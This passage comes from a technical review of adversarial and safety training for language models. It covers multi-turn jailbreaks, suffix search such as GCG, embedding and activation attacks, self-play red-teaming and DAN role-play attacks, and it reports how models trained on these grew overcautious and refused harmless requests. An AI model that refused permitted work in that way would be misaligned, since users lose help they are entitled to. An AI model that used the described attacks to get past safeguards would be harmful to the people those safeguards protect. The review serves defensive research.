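| *MTSA* | 69.2% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 38.4% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 8.4% | 85.7% | 20.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |

Neither crediting later consequences nor selecting risky turns was reliably better than plain DPO. Both helped on Qwen but didn't make the Llama model safer. The comparison tests only part of *MTSA*, because using the same conversations for every method excluded the attacker that improves during training. The older methods also needed different settings for each model, so tuning may explain some of the ranking.

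Ma and colleagues also tried spreading the reward over every turn. The model became less safe and refused less, probably because early turns are easy and mostly call for compliance. This does not necessarily contradict the case for training on early replies, because *MTSA* compares what follows from two different early replies. Spreading one final score over all the turns instead rewards a discussion of colour schemes as much as the decision that mattered.

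### Can single requests do the job?

None of these studies compared a model trained on single-message attacks with one trained on the same number of multi-turn attacks, so the benefit of using conversations at equal data size remains unknown. *TRACE* provides the best argument that developers may not need multi-turn attacks. In its main experiments, it trained only on single harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe reply.

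Different conversations can lead to much the same harmful answer, so learning to avoid that answer after a direct request might also help after a long conversation. The paper states when this should work:

$$\text{risk after training} \le \left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B+L$$

B is the original model's total risk in the conversations, and ρ is the share of that risk that arises where the user's intent matches a training request. Training reduced the probability of unsafe words after the training requests by a factor of at least e^Δ. The conversation history can change the probability of unsafe words by a factor of up to e^ε, and L is any risk that training added elsewhere.

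If ρ is 0.8, Δ is 2 and ε is 0.3, the bracket is about 0.4, so at most 40% of the original risk remains, plus L. If ε is 1, the bracket is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees an improvement. Training on single requests is therefore enough only if a conversation's history doesn't change the model's behaviour too much, and multi-turn attacks try to use that history to change it. B is also measured on the conversations that attackers have with the trained model, so the bound doesn't prove that this model is safer than the original was in the conversations attackers had with the original.

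In tests on five models and seven multi-turn attacks, the attacks succeeded 28.98% of the time on average, compared with 52.81% for earlier methods. Training on single requests can therefore help against multi-turn attacks, though more than a quarter still worked.

### Scripted users and long histories

The users in this training data differ from real people in several ways. They know their harmful goal from the start and usually pursue it for about five turns. In Ma and colleagues' study, they also follow a script, so their next message stays the same even if the model's reply has made it irrelevant. Attacks written by people remained the hardest for the study's trained models. The Llama model in the table replied safely to 98.8% of attacks built from the same source of harmful requests as its training data, but to only 58.5% of the human-written ones.

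*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models that also read images, makes a similar criticism of prewritten conversations. It uses 12,934 generated conversations for supervised training, then another 2,000 for reinforcement learning in which the attacker responds to the model's latest behaviour.

Long conversations also take more compute to train on. If each turn adds 200 tokens, processing a five-turn conversation once takes 1,000 tokens. Making a separate example for each reply, with all the preceding turns included, takes 200 + 400 + 600 + 800 + 1,000 = 3,000. Generating new continuations adds more tokens. *MTSA* used 1,176 tokens for training and 982 for continuations, about 20% more in total than the 1,792 needed to train on the last turn alone.

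When Ma and colleagues limited only the total length of a conversation, the model learned to write long replies to the easy early messages and use up its allowance before the difficult ones arrived. Adding a separate limit for each reply stopped this.

### Suspicion of ordinary follow-up questions

Many people who ask which character should be smiling really are drawing a poster, so a model trained to stop the attack at that point may start to refuse anyone who asks a series of related questions. Developers can add harmless conversations that begin the same way, but Ma and colleagues' results suggest this may not be enough. Half of their training conversations were harmless, yet needless refusals on XSTest doubled for Llama and more than tripled for Qwen. Using a larger share of harmless conversations reduced refusals only slightly.

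XSTest contains single requests, so even these figures don't show how the models treat follow-up questions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a more suitable test, with 30 harmless scenarios of 20 prompts each. Existing models complied less fully and refused more as the conversations went on, which the researchers attribute to the models losing track of the context. A developer would therefore need to run such a test before and after training to measure how much more suspicious the attacks had made the model. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates users with harmless purposes who keep talking after a refusal, for instance by asking a related question, so it could show whether a suspicious model starts helping again.

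Training can make a model safer without making it less helpful. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) trained two vision-language models on 11,270 conversations, using a reward that had two objectives and took account of the turn. It reports that attack success fell by more than 10% while helpfulness on multi-turn safety tests rose by at least 13%.

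## What should the model be trained to reply?

Rahman and colleagues replaced the harmful replies in their successful attacks with refusals, as many other projects do. Refusals are easy to write and easy for a judge model to recognise. But other replies can also follow the rules, and a refusal makes little sense when the user hasn't asked for anything.

### Five replies to one message

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbour's dog barks all night, and asks what he could put in its food to make it sleep.

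The chatbot could give a fixed apology, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." This gives him no dangerous information, but it doesn't warn him that the tablets in his cupboard might kill the dog. The chatbot could instead change the subject by suggesting they talk about gardening, which keeps the conversation going but makes it seem to have missed the problem.

A refusal that gives a reason would include the warning. Alternatively, the chatbot could disagree with him. It could sympathise about the lost sleep, object to drugging someone else's pet and ask whether he has spoken to the neighbour. Disagreeing would still work if he had announced his plan without asking for anything, whereas a refusal needs a request.

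Finally, it could give partial help. It could explain, without naming drugs or doses, that vets sometimes prescribe sedatives after examining an animal, and offer to help him write to the neighbour.

Early research did not identify one best way for chatbots to answer abuse. Xu and colleagues, who collected BAD, reviewed several studies. In one, people preferred apologetic, sympathetic replies to evasive or insulting ones. In another, evading the remark and using the user's name did most to prevent further abuse. In a third, the best reply depended on the type of offence.

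### Four ways to teach a reply

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the target reply, but it may also pick up accidental features of the examples. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* used 20 refusal wordings to keep the model from overfitting to one, but a model trained only on those 20 gets no examples of disagreement or partial help.

Preference training adds a worse reply for comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Yan and colleagues used as a baseline, has this loss:

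$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the conversation, y⁺ is the better reply, y⁻ is the worse one, and σ is the logistic function. π is a reply's probability under the model in training, and π_old is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the better reply has become, and the second measures this for the worse reply. The loss falls as the first logarithm increases relative to the second, and β controls how large the difference must be before the loss becomes small.

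At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the warning about the dog and halves the probability of a reply naming a drug. The bracket is then log 4, or 1.39. If β is 1, the loss falls to 0.22. If β is 0.1, it falls only to 0.63, so training keeps making the warning more probable relative to the other reply.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the better reply became half as probable and the worse one an eighth as probable, the bracket would still be log 4. The model would then be less likely to give the reply the developers wanted and more likely to give some third reply that nobody had checked. Developers can guard against this by also training the model to imitate the better reply.

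Negative training uses only the bad reply. One version, unlikelihood training, adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each token in that reply, where p is the token's probability. The loss is 2.30 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 for one with a probability of 0.1. This penalizes many words that are harmless by themselves, since they make up most of a dangerous reply, and it gives the model no example of what to write instead. Niu and Bansal's max-margin term didn't give one either. Negative training therefore needs good replies alongside the bad ones.

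Reinforcement learning removes the need to write ideal replies, but someone still has to define which replies deserve a high score. If the reward measures only safety, the fixed apology gets the maximum score for every message, even a question about the weather.

### Replacing unsafe replies or rewriting the training data

Xu and colleagues compared two ways to make a chatbot change the subject when a conversation became offensive. They started from a version of Meta's BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters.

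In the two-stage design, a separate safety classifier checks the user's message and the chatbot's proposed reply. If it flags either, the system sends a prepared reply instead. In most of the experiments, this was an invitation to discuss a different topic, drawn at random from 1,087 harmless ones. The prepared reply then becomes part of the conversation history, so the chatbot can continue from it.

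The other design, which the researchers called "baked-in" safety, used the classifier before training. Whenever the classifier flagged the last message or the reply in a training example, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. The chatbot learned from these rewritten examples and then ran without a classifier. This takes less computing power, and people who download the model can't simply switch the protection off.

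Three people judged each chatbot's replies to the same 180 adversarial conversations:

| System | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot without protection | 55.0% |
| Baked-in safety, trained from scratch | 68.3% |
| Baked-in safety, fine-tuned | 75.6% |
| Baked-in safety, fine-tuned with a second classifier's labels | 78.3% |
| Separate classifier, ordinary training data | 87.2% |
| Separate classifier, trained also on BAD | 94.4% |
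| The same, with a second classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

The classifier behind the 75.6% result achieved 87.2% when it ran separately, so the chatbot had not learned everything the classifier could detect. With the second classifier, the gap was smaller (78.3% and 83.9%). The BAD-trained classifier achieved 94.4%, but the test conversations came from the same kind of collection as its training data. The researchers also did not use it to rewrite training examples, so its score can't be compared fairly with the baked-in results.

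The model trained from scratch changed the subject 97.2% of the time when it continued discussions from Reddit, but only 0.4% of the time in friendly conversations between crowdworkers. It may have learned to react to Reddit's style instead of to offensive meaning. This would explain why it did poorly on the test, where attackers could write in a chatty, inoffensive style.

Developers also have to decide how many rewritten examples to include. At the lowest setting, one fine-tuned model changed the subject in 0.2% of its replies to Reddit discussions, and an automatic classifier flagged 7.5% of all its replies as unsafe. At the highest setting, the classifier flagged only 0.9%, but the model changed the subject 66.1% of the time.

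### Why deleting offensive examples is not enough

Developers could instead delete offensive conversations before training, so they don't have to choose a target reply. Xu and colleagues tried this with smaller models. A classifier flagged 15.9% of replies from a model trained on all the Reddit data. Deleting every example with an offensive message or reply lowered the rate to 5.8%. Deleting everything by users who were often offensive removed about 70% of the data but lowered the rate only to 11.1%.

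Deleting offensive training data can make a model less likely to start an offensive exchange, but it also removes examples that could teach the model how to answer a hostile user. These models copied users' messages, and they had also learned from friendly conversations to agree with people. When a user talked about going to the park to steal things, the unprotected BlenderBot replied that it sounded like a lot of fun. The developers of DialoGPT, another chatbot, had removed offensive forums from its training data, yet it gave acceptable replies in only 52.8% of the adversarial conversations.

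Rewriting the offensive examples reduced the flagged share to 0.05%, but at first the small model changed the subject too often to hold a normal conversation. Fine-tuning it only on friendly conversations then raised the flagged share to 13.2%. Adding enough changes of subject to the fine-tuning data lowered the share to 0.2% without making the model change the subject too often. Developers who add safe replies early in training may therefore need to include them again later.

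### Accepting criticism

Changing the subject is a particularly poor reply when the user is complaining about something the chatbot has just said. In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) collected better replies. They took excerpts from BAD that ended with an offensive message, had crowdworkers object to that message, and had other workers write a polite reply that accepted the criticism. They kept 7,881 dialogues after checks.

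BlenderBot originally apologised after 19.2% of objections. After fine-tuning on a mixture of these dialogues and ordinary conversations, it apologised after about 90%. Judges chose the fine-tuned model's reply over the original's as more likely to lead to a civil conversation 83% of the time. The figure was 81% against BlenderBot with a separate safety classifier, which tended to answer complaints by proposing a new topic.

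The ordinary conversations came with short descriptions of the speakers, but the dialogues about criticism did not. In a trial that kept the descriptions, the model apparently took their absence as a sign that someone had criticised it. "Sorry" appeared in a quarter of its replies to ordinary messages, and only 40% of those replies suited the conversation. Removing the descriptions reduced the share of replies containing "sorry" to 6.1%, close to the original model's 4.7%.

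The model could still misunderstand who was being criticised. In one conversation, it mentioned that American women could not vote until 1920. The user called this sexist, and the model apologised as if the remark had been about its own behaviour.

The apologies are also questionable. The model's most common reply thanked the user and promised to reflect on the criticism, but nothing updated the model afterwards, so it could give the same offensive reply in its next conversation. Ung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A developer who values honesty might prefer a reply that admits the mistake without promising to learn from it.

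### Disagreeing with the user

*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents 58,137 conversations for teaching chatbots to address bad behaviour instead of avoiding it. In each conversation, one speaker says something rude, unethical or dangerous, and the other tries to change that person's mind. GPT-3 drafted the first speaker's messages, partly to spare people from writing them, and crowdworkers wrote the constructive replies.

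Before replying, a worker chose or wrote a rule of thumb, such as "You should look out for others." The researchers designed the replies to show empathy, ask questions before confronting the speaker, and suggest something better to do. Annotators also marked situations that needed human intervention, such as medical emergencies, because no chatbot reply could resolve them.

Prost is a chatbot trained on this collection and on ordinary conversations. On 400 test examples, judges preferred Prost's replies 59.1% of the time and those of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, 20.2% of the time. Part of this lead was to be expected, because only Prost had trained on the same kind of conversation as the test examples. Prost did slightly better when it wrote a rule of thumb before each reply. Judges preferred this version 29.6% of the time and the version without rules 21.9%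 of the time, and called the rest ties.

The two versions differed much more when they answered offensive remarks from Reddit:

| Model | Disagreed | Agreed | Reply marked offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Prost without rules | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Prost with rules | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% |

The automatic classifier rated the version that disagreed most as the most offensive. Kim and colleagues think this happened because a reply that rejects an insult often repeats it, and classifiers can miss the word "not". A developer who uses such a classifier to choose target replies may discard good disagreements and keep bland replies. InstructGPT's replies were neutral 90% of the time, which looks safe by this measure, but a user who makes a racist remark may take a neutral reply as approval.

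Disagreement also raises the question of whose values the chatbot should express. Nearly all the workers lived in the United States, and most were white and leaned liberal. Kim and colleagues warn that some of the rules are debatable and might be inappropriate in other cultures. They put the rules in a separate model so developers can update them without retraining the whole chatbot, though someone still has to choose the new rules.

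### Rewarding help within limits

Disagreeing is a suitable reply when a user says something objectionable, but many difficult requests also have legitimate uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle these "dual-use" requests. Its predecessor, o3, had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on the user's apparent intent. For example, o3 fully answered one request for technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance, but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

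The new method instead assesses whether the reply is safe. In the supervised stage, a model receives each request together with OpenAI's written safety policy and produces reasoning and an answer. The model can answer fully, give general information without operational details, or refuse with an explanation and alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe answers. The remaining training examples omit the policy text, so the new model has to learn to apply the policy without seeing it.

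The reinforcement learning stage uses a simple reward:

$$r=h\times s$$

Here h is the reply's helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. If the model gives the man with the noisy neighbour the name and dose of a drug, with h = 1 and s = 0, the reward is 0. A fixed apology with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and partial help with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. If the reward were the average of h and s, the dangerous answer would earn 0.5, nearly as much as the apology's 0.55.

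Multiplying the scores still leaves some incentive to take risks. A more detailed reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 would earn 0.72, more than the completely safe partial help. The safety score therefore has to fall steeply enough to outweigh the gain in helpfulness when extra detail becomes dangerous.

The most informative test compared the old and new methods on two models with the same architecture and otherwise the same training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method made replies to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for harmless and malicious requests. It also raised the average helpfulness of safe replies to malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale.

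That last gain depends partly on what OpenAI chose to count as helpful. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2, and a useful alternative 3 or more, so a model that adds advice to its refusals will score higher even if malicious users ignore the advice. OpenAI had also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy forbade anything that resembled instructions, while the new one forbids only replies that would make a harmful act materially easier, so a general account of how car thieves operate became acceptable.

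People who had not seen the policy also judged replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe and 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30%. This is better evidence that the method improved replies, although OpenAI ran the study itself and some reviewers may have missed technical dangers.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5's remaining failures were less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also more capable and differed from o3 in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole difference.

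An attacker could still collect several partial answers and combine them, as in the multi-turn attacks on the bookshop assistant. Yuan and colleagues graded each reply separately, so their evaluation would not reveal this problem. Their policy still takes some account of intent. If a user says that he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even when the information he requests would otherwise be allowed.

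### Using a second model to improve replies

A separate classifier usually blocks the whole reply even if only one sentence is dangerous. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the classifier with a model that suggests improvements. In this system, WaltzRL, a conversation model drafts a reply, and a feedback model decides whether the draft is unsafe or needlessly refuses a harmless request. If so, it writes advice, and the conversation model revises the draft once.

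The researchers trained both models together with reinforcement learning. The conversation model earns 1 point for a reply that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the change in that score after its advice, so it earns 1 point for turning a bad reply into a good one, loses 1 for doing the reverse, and earns 0 if the score stays the same. It receives this reward only if it also judged the original draft correctly.

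Both models began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that models often refuse.

| System | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| No further training, with a blocking classifier | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on one model | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The same, with a blocking classifier | 5.3% | 14.9% |
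| Two models, no further training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

WaltzRL reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6%, the result emphasised in the paper's abstract. Training one model with the same reward lowered it to 13.2%, so the second model was responsible for only part of the improvement. The training prompts also came partly from WildJailbreak. The second model made a much larger difference on FORTRESS, which the researchers did not use for training. Attack success there fell from 40.4% to 22.8% with one trained model and to 6.2% with WaltzRL.

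Explanations mattered most for reducing needless refusals. In another experiment, the researchers told an untrained conversation model exactly which drafts were unsafe or overcautious, using only a standard sentence instead of an explanation. Attack success fell to 7.0%, but over-refusal was still 16.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a reason before it will answer something that looks risky.

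The feedback model requires extra computation, although it prompted revisions on only 6.7% of ordinary requests. The reward is also cruder than OpenAI's, because a bare refusal of a harmful request scores the same as one that explains the danger and offers an alternative. This reward therefore does not train the conversation model to favor the second kind of refusal.

### Keeping the refusal but improving it

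*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep the model's refusals clear and make them more useful by adding explanations and constructive alternatives. It contrasts this approach with work that replaces refusals with other safe content. Keeping the refusal makes it easier for users and judge models to see what the model won't help with, but leaves less room for the partial answers that OpenAI's method allows.

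*PsychoSafe* (2026) provides 8,019 prompts paired with refusals that acknowledge what the user needs, explain the problem with the request and suggest an alternative. The man who asked about the dog would get sympathy for his lost sleep along with the refusal. The paper reports up to 28% higher refusal quality with no loss of other abilities. But the criteria for quality were based on psychological principles similar to those behind the training replies, so the result doesn't show that real users would be more likely to accept the refusal or follow the advice.

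## What changes when new attacks are generated during training?

Even with carefully chosen target replies, a model only learns about the kinds of attack in its training data. A fixed dataset contains attacks that worked on an earlier model, and they stay the same while training changes the model. For example, after Samvelyan and colleagues retrained a model on attacks from Rainbow Teaming, a new search still found many attacks that worked on it.

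In the min-max formula, the inner maximum depends on the model's current parameters, so a developer who follows the formula has to find new attacks whenever the parameters change. Developers who train on a fixed dataset find attacks once, and Ge and colleagues did so four times in *MART*. Researchers have since tried to find new attacks throughout training, either by computing them or by having a language model write them.

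### Searching for text

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduce Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a safety training method that searches for new attacks as the model trains. They contrast it with a 2023 experiment in which Jain and colleagues trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts because computing new attacks took too much time.

In the notation of *MixAT* (2025), a text search that adds a string to a forbidden request looks for

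$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s}\;\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x\oplus s)$$

Here x is the request, s is the added string, ⊕ joins the two, and ŷ is the harmful reply the attacker wants. The search finds the s that makes ŷ most probable. Training then teaches the model to refuse the combined message, and the next search runs against the updated model.

The search is slow because text is made of separate tokens, which a program can't adjust by small amounts. It has to try replacement tokens and run the model to see how well they work. At the speed that *WildTeaming at Scale* estimated for the search program GCG, producing 2,000 candidate attacks would take 1,000 hours, before any training.

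Mazeika and colleagues describe R2D2 as highly efficient and report that it was more robust against GCG than any earlier defence. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats R2D2 as a way to develop attacks and defences together.

Training on shorter strings might also reduce the computation needed. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on added strings of one length can protect a model against much longer ones. The protected length grows with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length would quadruple the protected length.

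### Changing embeddings instead of words

A language model begins by converting each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A word can't be shifted slightly, but its embedding can, so the method from image recognition becomes usable again. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, called their version continuous adversarial training, or CAT. An attack of this kind looks for

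$$\hat{\delta}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid e_x+\delta)$$

where e_x stands for the embeddings of the request, δ is the change and ε limits its size. The program can calculate how a small change to each number would affect the probability of the harmful reply, then move all the numbers at once in the most damaging direction. It doesn't have to test words one by one, and Xhonneux and Günnemann describe the saving as orders of magnitude.

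CAT combines two losses. One trains the model to behave safely despite the altered embeddings, and the other trains it on ordinary data to keep it useful. The researchers also proposed CAPO, a form of preference training that uses the same kind of attack but needs no ordinary data.

An altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, so a user could not type the attack. Surprisingly, this training also helps against attacks written in text, as Xhonneux and Günnemann reported. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It analyses linear transformers, a simplified kind of language model, and derives an upper bound on their error under attacks on the original input. The bound falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings.

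ε still needs a limit, because a large enough change could move the embedding of "carrots" to that of "grapes", and the reply that was right for the original message would then be wrong. The paper also proposes ER-CAT, an improved method that adds a penalty suggested by the theory, and tests it on six real language models and six attacks.

Other successors combine methods or try to save more computation. *MixAT* adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* reports that its running time is close to CAT's. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses a low-rank defence to reduce the computation needed for training. It draws on representation fine-tuning, which learns small adjustments to a model's internal activity and leaves most of the model unchanged.

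### Changing the model's internal activity

After the embeddings, each layer of the model produces activations, further lists of numbers that the next layer uses. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues altered these activations in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). They divided the model into an early part f, which turns text into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. With the attack written as an added change, the training objective is

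$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

The loss L measures how far the model is from giving the harmless reply yᵢ. Each request usually comes with a harmful reply as well, and the attack chooses δᵢ, a change limited to a small size, to make that reply more probable. Separate harmless data helps preserve normal behaviour.

Developers hope that differently worded attacks produce similar activations somewhere inside the model, which would let them protect against many attacks without finding the wording of each. This method also avoids the slow search for words, since the program calculates the change directly, as in CAT.

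| Method | What the attack changes | Relative cost of an attack | Could a user send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Text | High, because of the search | Yes |
| Continuous adversarial training | Embeddings | Orders of magnitude lower than text search | Usually not |
| Latent adversarial training | Activations | Avoids text search, like the embedding method | No |

In a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, latent adversarial training reduced the success of HarmBench's prepared attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 25.9% to 2.3%, but the model then refused nearly all of XSTest's harmless requests. This training attacks the model's activations, which can push it towards a harmful reply after any request, so the model may learn to refuse requests regardless of their content. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

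### One model plays attacker and defender

A language model can write an attack much faster than GCG can search for one, and the result is something a user could actually send. Liu and colleagues used this approach in Self-RedTeam, where a single model alternates between attacking and defending, with different instructions for each role.

The attacker rewrites a plain request, called a seed. It should make a harmful seed harder to recognise without changing its purpose, and make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. For the bookshop assistant, the attacker could turn a harmful request for the culprit's name into a quiz. It could reword a harmless question about which detective novels feature a gardener to sound like an attempt to identify a murderer.

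Without harmless seeds, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites only half the seeds of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged.

The attacker and defender both write private reasoning before their public messages. The defender sees only the attack, and the judge model ignores the reasoning. In the main experiments, the judge was WildGuard-7B, a classifier that decides whether the attack is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

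The defender gains points for a safe reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful messages and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the reverse. The attacker gets the opposite score. If each part is worth one point, the defender's scores are:

| Judge's label for the message | Safe refusal | Safe reply without a refusal | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
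| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A refusal therefore earns more than safe, partial help when the message is harmful, unlike in the method OpenAI used for GPT-5.

The game also has two smaller rewards. Both roles earn points for separating their reasoning from their answer. The attacker earns points if the judge gives its rewritten message the same label as the seed, which discourages it from turning a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

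After each batch of games, the training program standardises the scores for each role separately, then updates the shared model by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found separate standardisation important because the same parameters must learn from opposite rewards. In the full method, the model also trains on 30,000 ordinary examples with answers from the original model. These help preserve its conversational quality, which declined when it trained on the game alone.

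### Why the ideal defender is safe

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. A judge scores each reply from −1 to 1. Unsafe replies score −1, and safe replies, which include all refusals, score at least 0. The defender's goal is a high average score, and the attacker's is a low one.

Let V(A, D) be the defender's average score when the attacker uses strategy A and the defender uses strategy D. At a Nash equilibrium (A\*, D\*), neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof has two steps:

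1. A defender that refuses everything never scores below 0, whatever the attacker sends. The equilibrium defender must do at least as well against A\*, or it would switch to refusing. So V(A\*, D\*) ≥ 0.
2. Suppose D\* gives an unsafe reply to some message. An attacker that always sent this message would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well for itself, so V(A\*, D\*) ≤ −1.

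Both inequalities can't be true, so no such message exists. The same argument rules out any other score below 0.

The theorem describes an equilibrium but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, does not show that training will reach one. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and small changes to the parameters may never lead to the best strategy for either side.

"Safe" also means only that the judge gave the reply an acceptable score. If the judge misses some kind of harmful reply, a defender can give such replies at equilibrium without losing points.

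A model that refuses every message also satisfies the theorem's conclusion, since it always scores 0. The proof uses that model to establish safety, but doesn't show whether the equilibrium defender is any more helpful than it. Self-RedTeam depends on its harmless seeds and ordinary examples for helpfulness.

One less obvious gap between the theorem and the trained model is that the proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each message, while real models choose words partly at random. With random replies, the proof limits only the average score for a message. If a model gave a reply worth 0.5 on 19 tries out of 20 and an unsafe reply on the other, its average would still be 0.425.

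The attacker in the second step must also be able to send any message. A trained attacker rewrites seeds in readable language, so it may never try some of the strings that GCG would find. The game has only one message and one reply, so the theorem does not cover multi-turn attacks either.

The guarantee also depends on the rewards. In the table above, a harmful reply to a message labelled harmless scores 0, the same as a needless refusal, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that the reply was safe. The guarantee holds for these rewards only if avoiding harm is worth more than refusing correctly. For example, if avoiding harm is worth two points and refusing correctly is worth one, the harmful reply scores −1 and the needless refusal scores 1.

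### What self-play achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-14B, the full method reduced attack success from 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 16.9% to 8.0% on WildGuardTest. Both tests use attacks prepared in advance. The method also reduced the success of three programs that adapted their attacks to the trained models, though by widely varying amounts.

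The researchers compared self-play with reinforcement learning on fixed prompts. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B. DAN is a collection of attacks that tell a model to act as a character without rules.

| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench attacks | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 21.7% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 9.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% |
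| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Fixed prompts and ordinary examples | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play without the ordinary examples gave the lowest attack success rates. Adding those examples raised the rates, and self-play no longer outperformed fixed prompts on DAN.

The other models show a similar pattern. When both methods included ordinary examples, self-play did better than fixed prompts on WildJailbreak for all five models, but slightly worse on DAN for four of them. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds, so self-play's largest and most consistent advantage was on attacks related to its training data.

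The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of generating attacks during training. The fixed prompts were apparently the same plain requests that served as seeds, so the model trained on them had no disguised requests in its training data. Self-play both disguised the requests and kept changing them. Training another model on a fixed set of disguised attacks would have helped separate the two effects, and WildJailbreak already contained such a set.

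Self-play could also teach safe behaviour to a model that had almost none. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been modified to remove its refusals. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded against it 99.1% of the time before training and 24.0% afterwards.

### More varied attacks

When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it put the request inside a detailed story or situation in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the attacker also used softened wording and hints, and presented some harmful requests as morally worthy.

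The researchers summarised this variety using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i. If an attacker uses four tactics equally often, H is 2 and 2^H is 4, so 2^H is a kind of effective number of tactics. This number was 4.6 for the attacker trained in self-play and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. GPT-4o labeled about 250 attacks from each attacker with one main tactic per attack, even when an attack combined several.

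In self-play, the defender gradually learns to resist a popular tactic, so the attacker must look for a new one.

Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those from an attacker trained alone, but only about 4% more varied than those the same model wrote before any training. Much of the benefit therefore came from preventing the loss of variety that training an attacker alone can cause.

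Liu and colleagues also cite perplexity as evidence that the attacks were new. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Under the original model, it was 24.74 for attacks from the full method and 8.62 for the comparison attacks, but the paper attributes the lower number to the attacker trained alone in its text and to the original model in a table. In either case, strange wording alone can raise perplexity, so this is weaker evidence of new tactics than the tactic count.

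### The cost of sharing one model

Without the ordinary examples, self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed prompts, roughly as expected given that the extra attacks increased the number of training examples by 50%. With the ordinary examples, both methods took about three and a half hours on Llama-3.1-8B, while self-play took 15% longer on Qwen2.5-7B. Self-play needed no additional processor memory because it used one model for both roles.

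However, sharing parameters between the attacker and defender can interfere with the attacks. During self-play, the Llama-3.1-8B attacker refused about 25% of requests to write an attack, while the three Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% or less. Llama still became safer, but the defender may have learned very little from the refusals.

### Separate models with different goals

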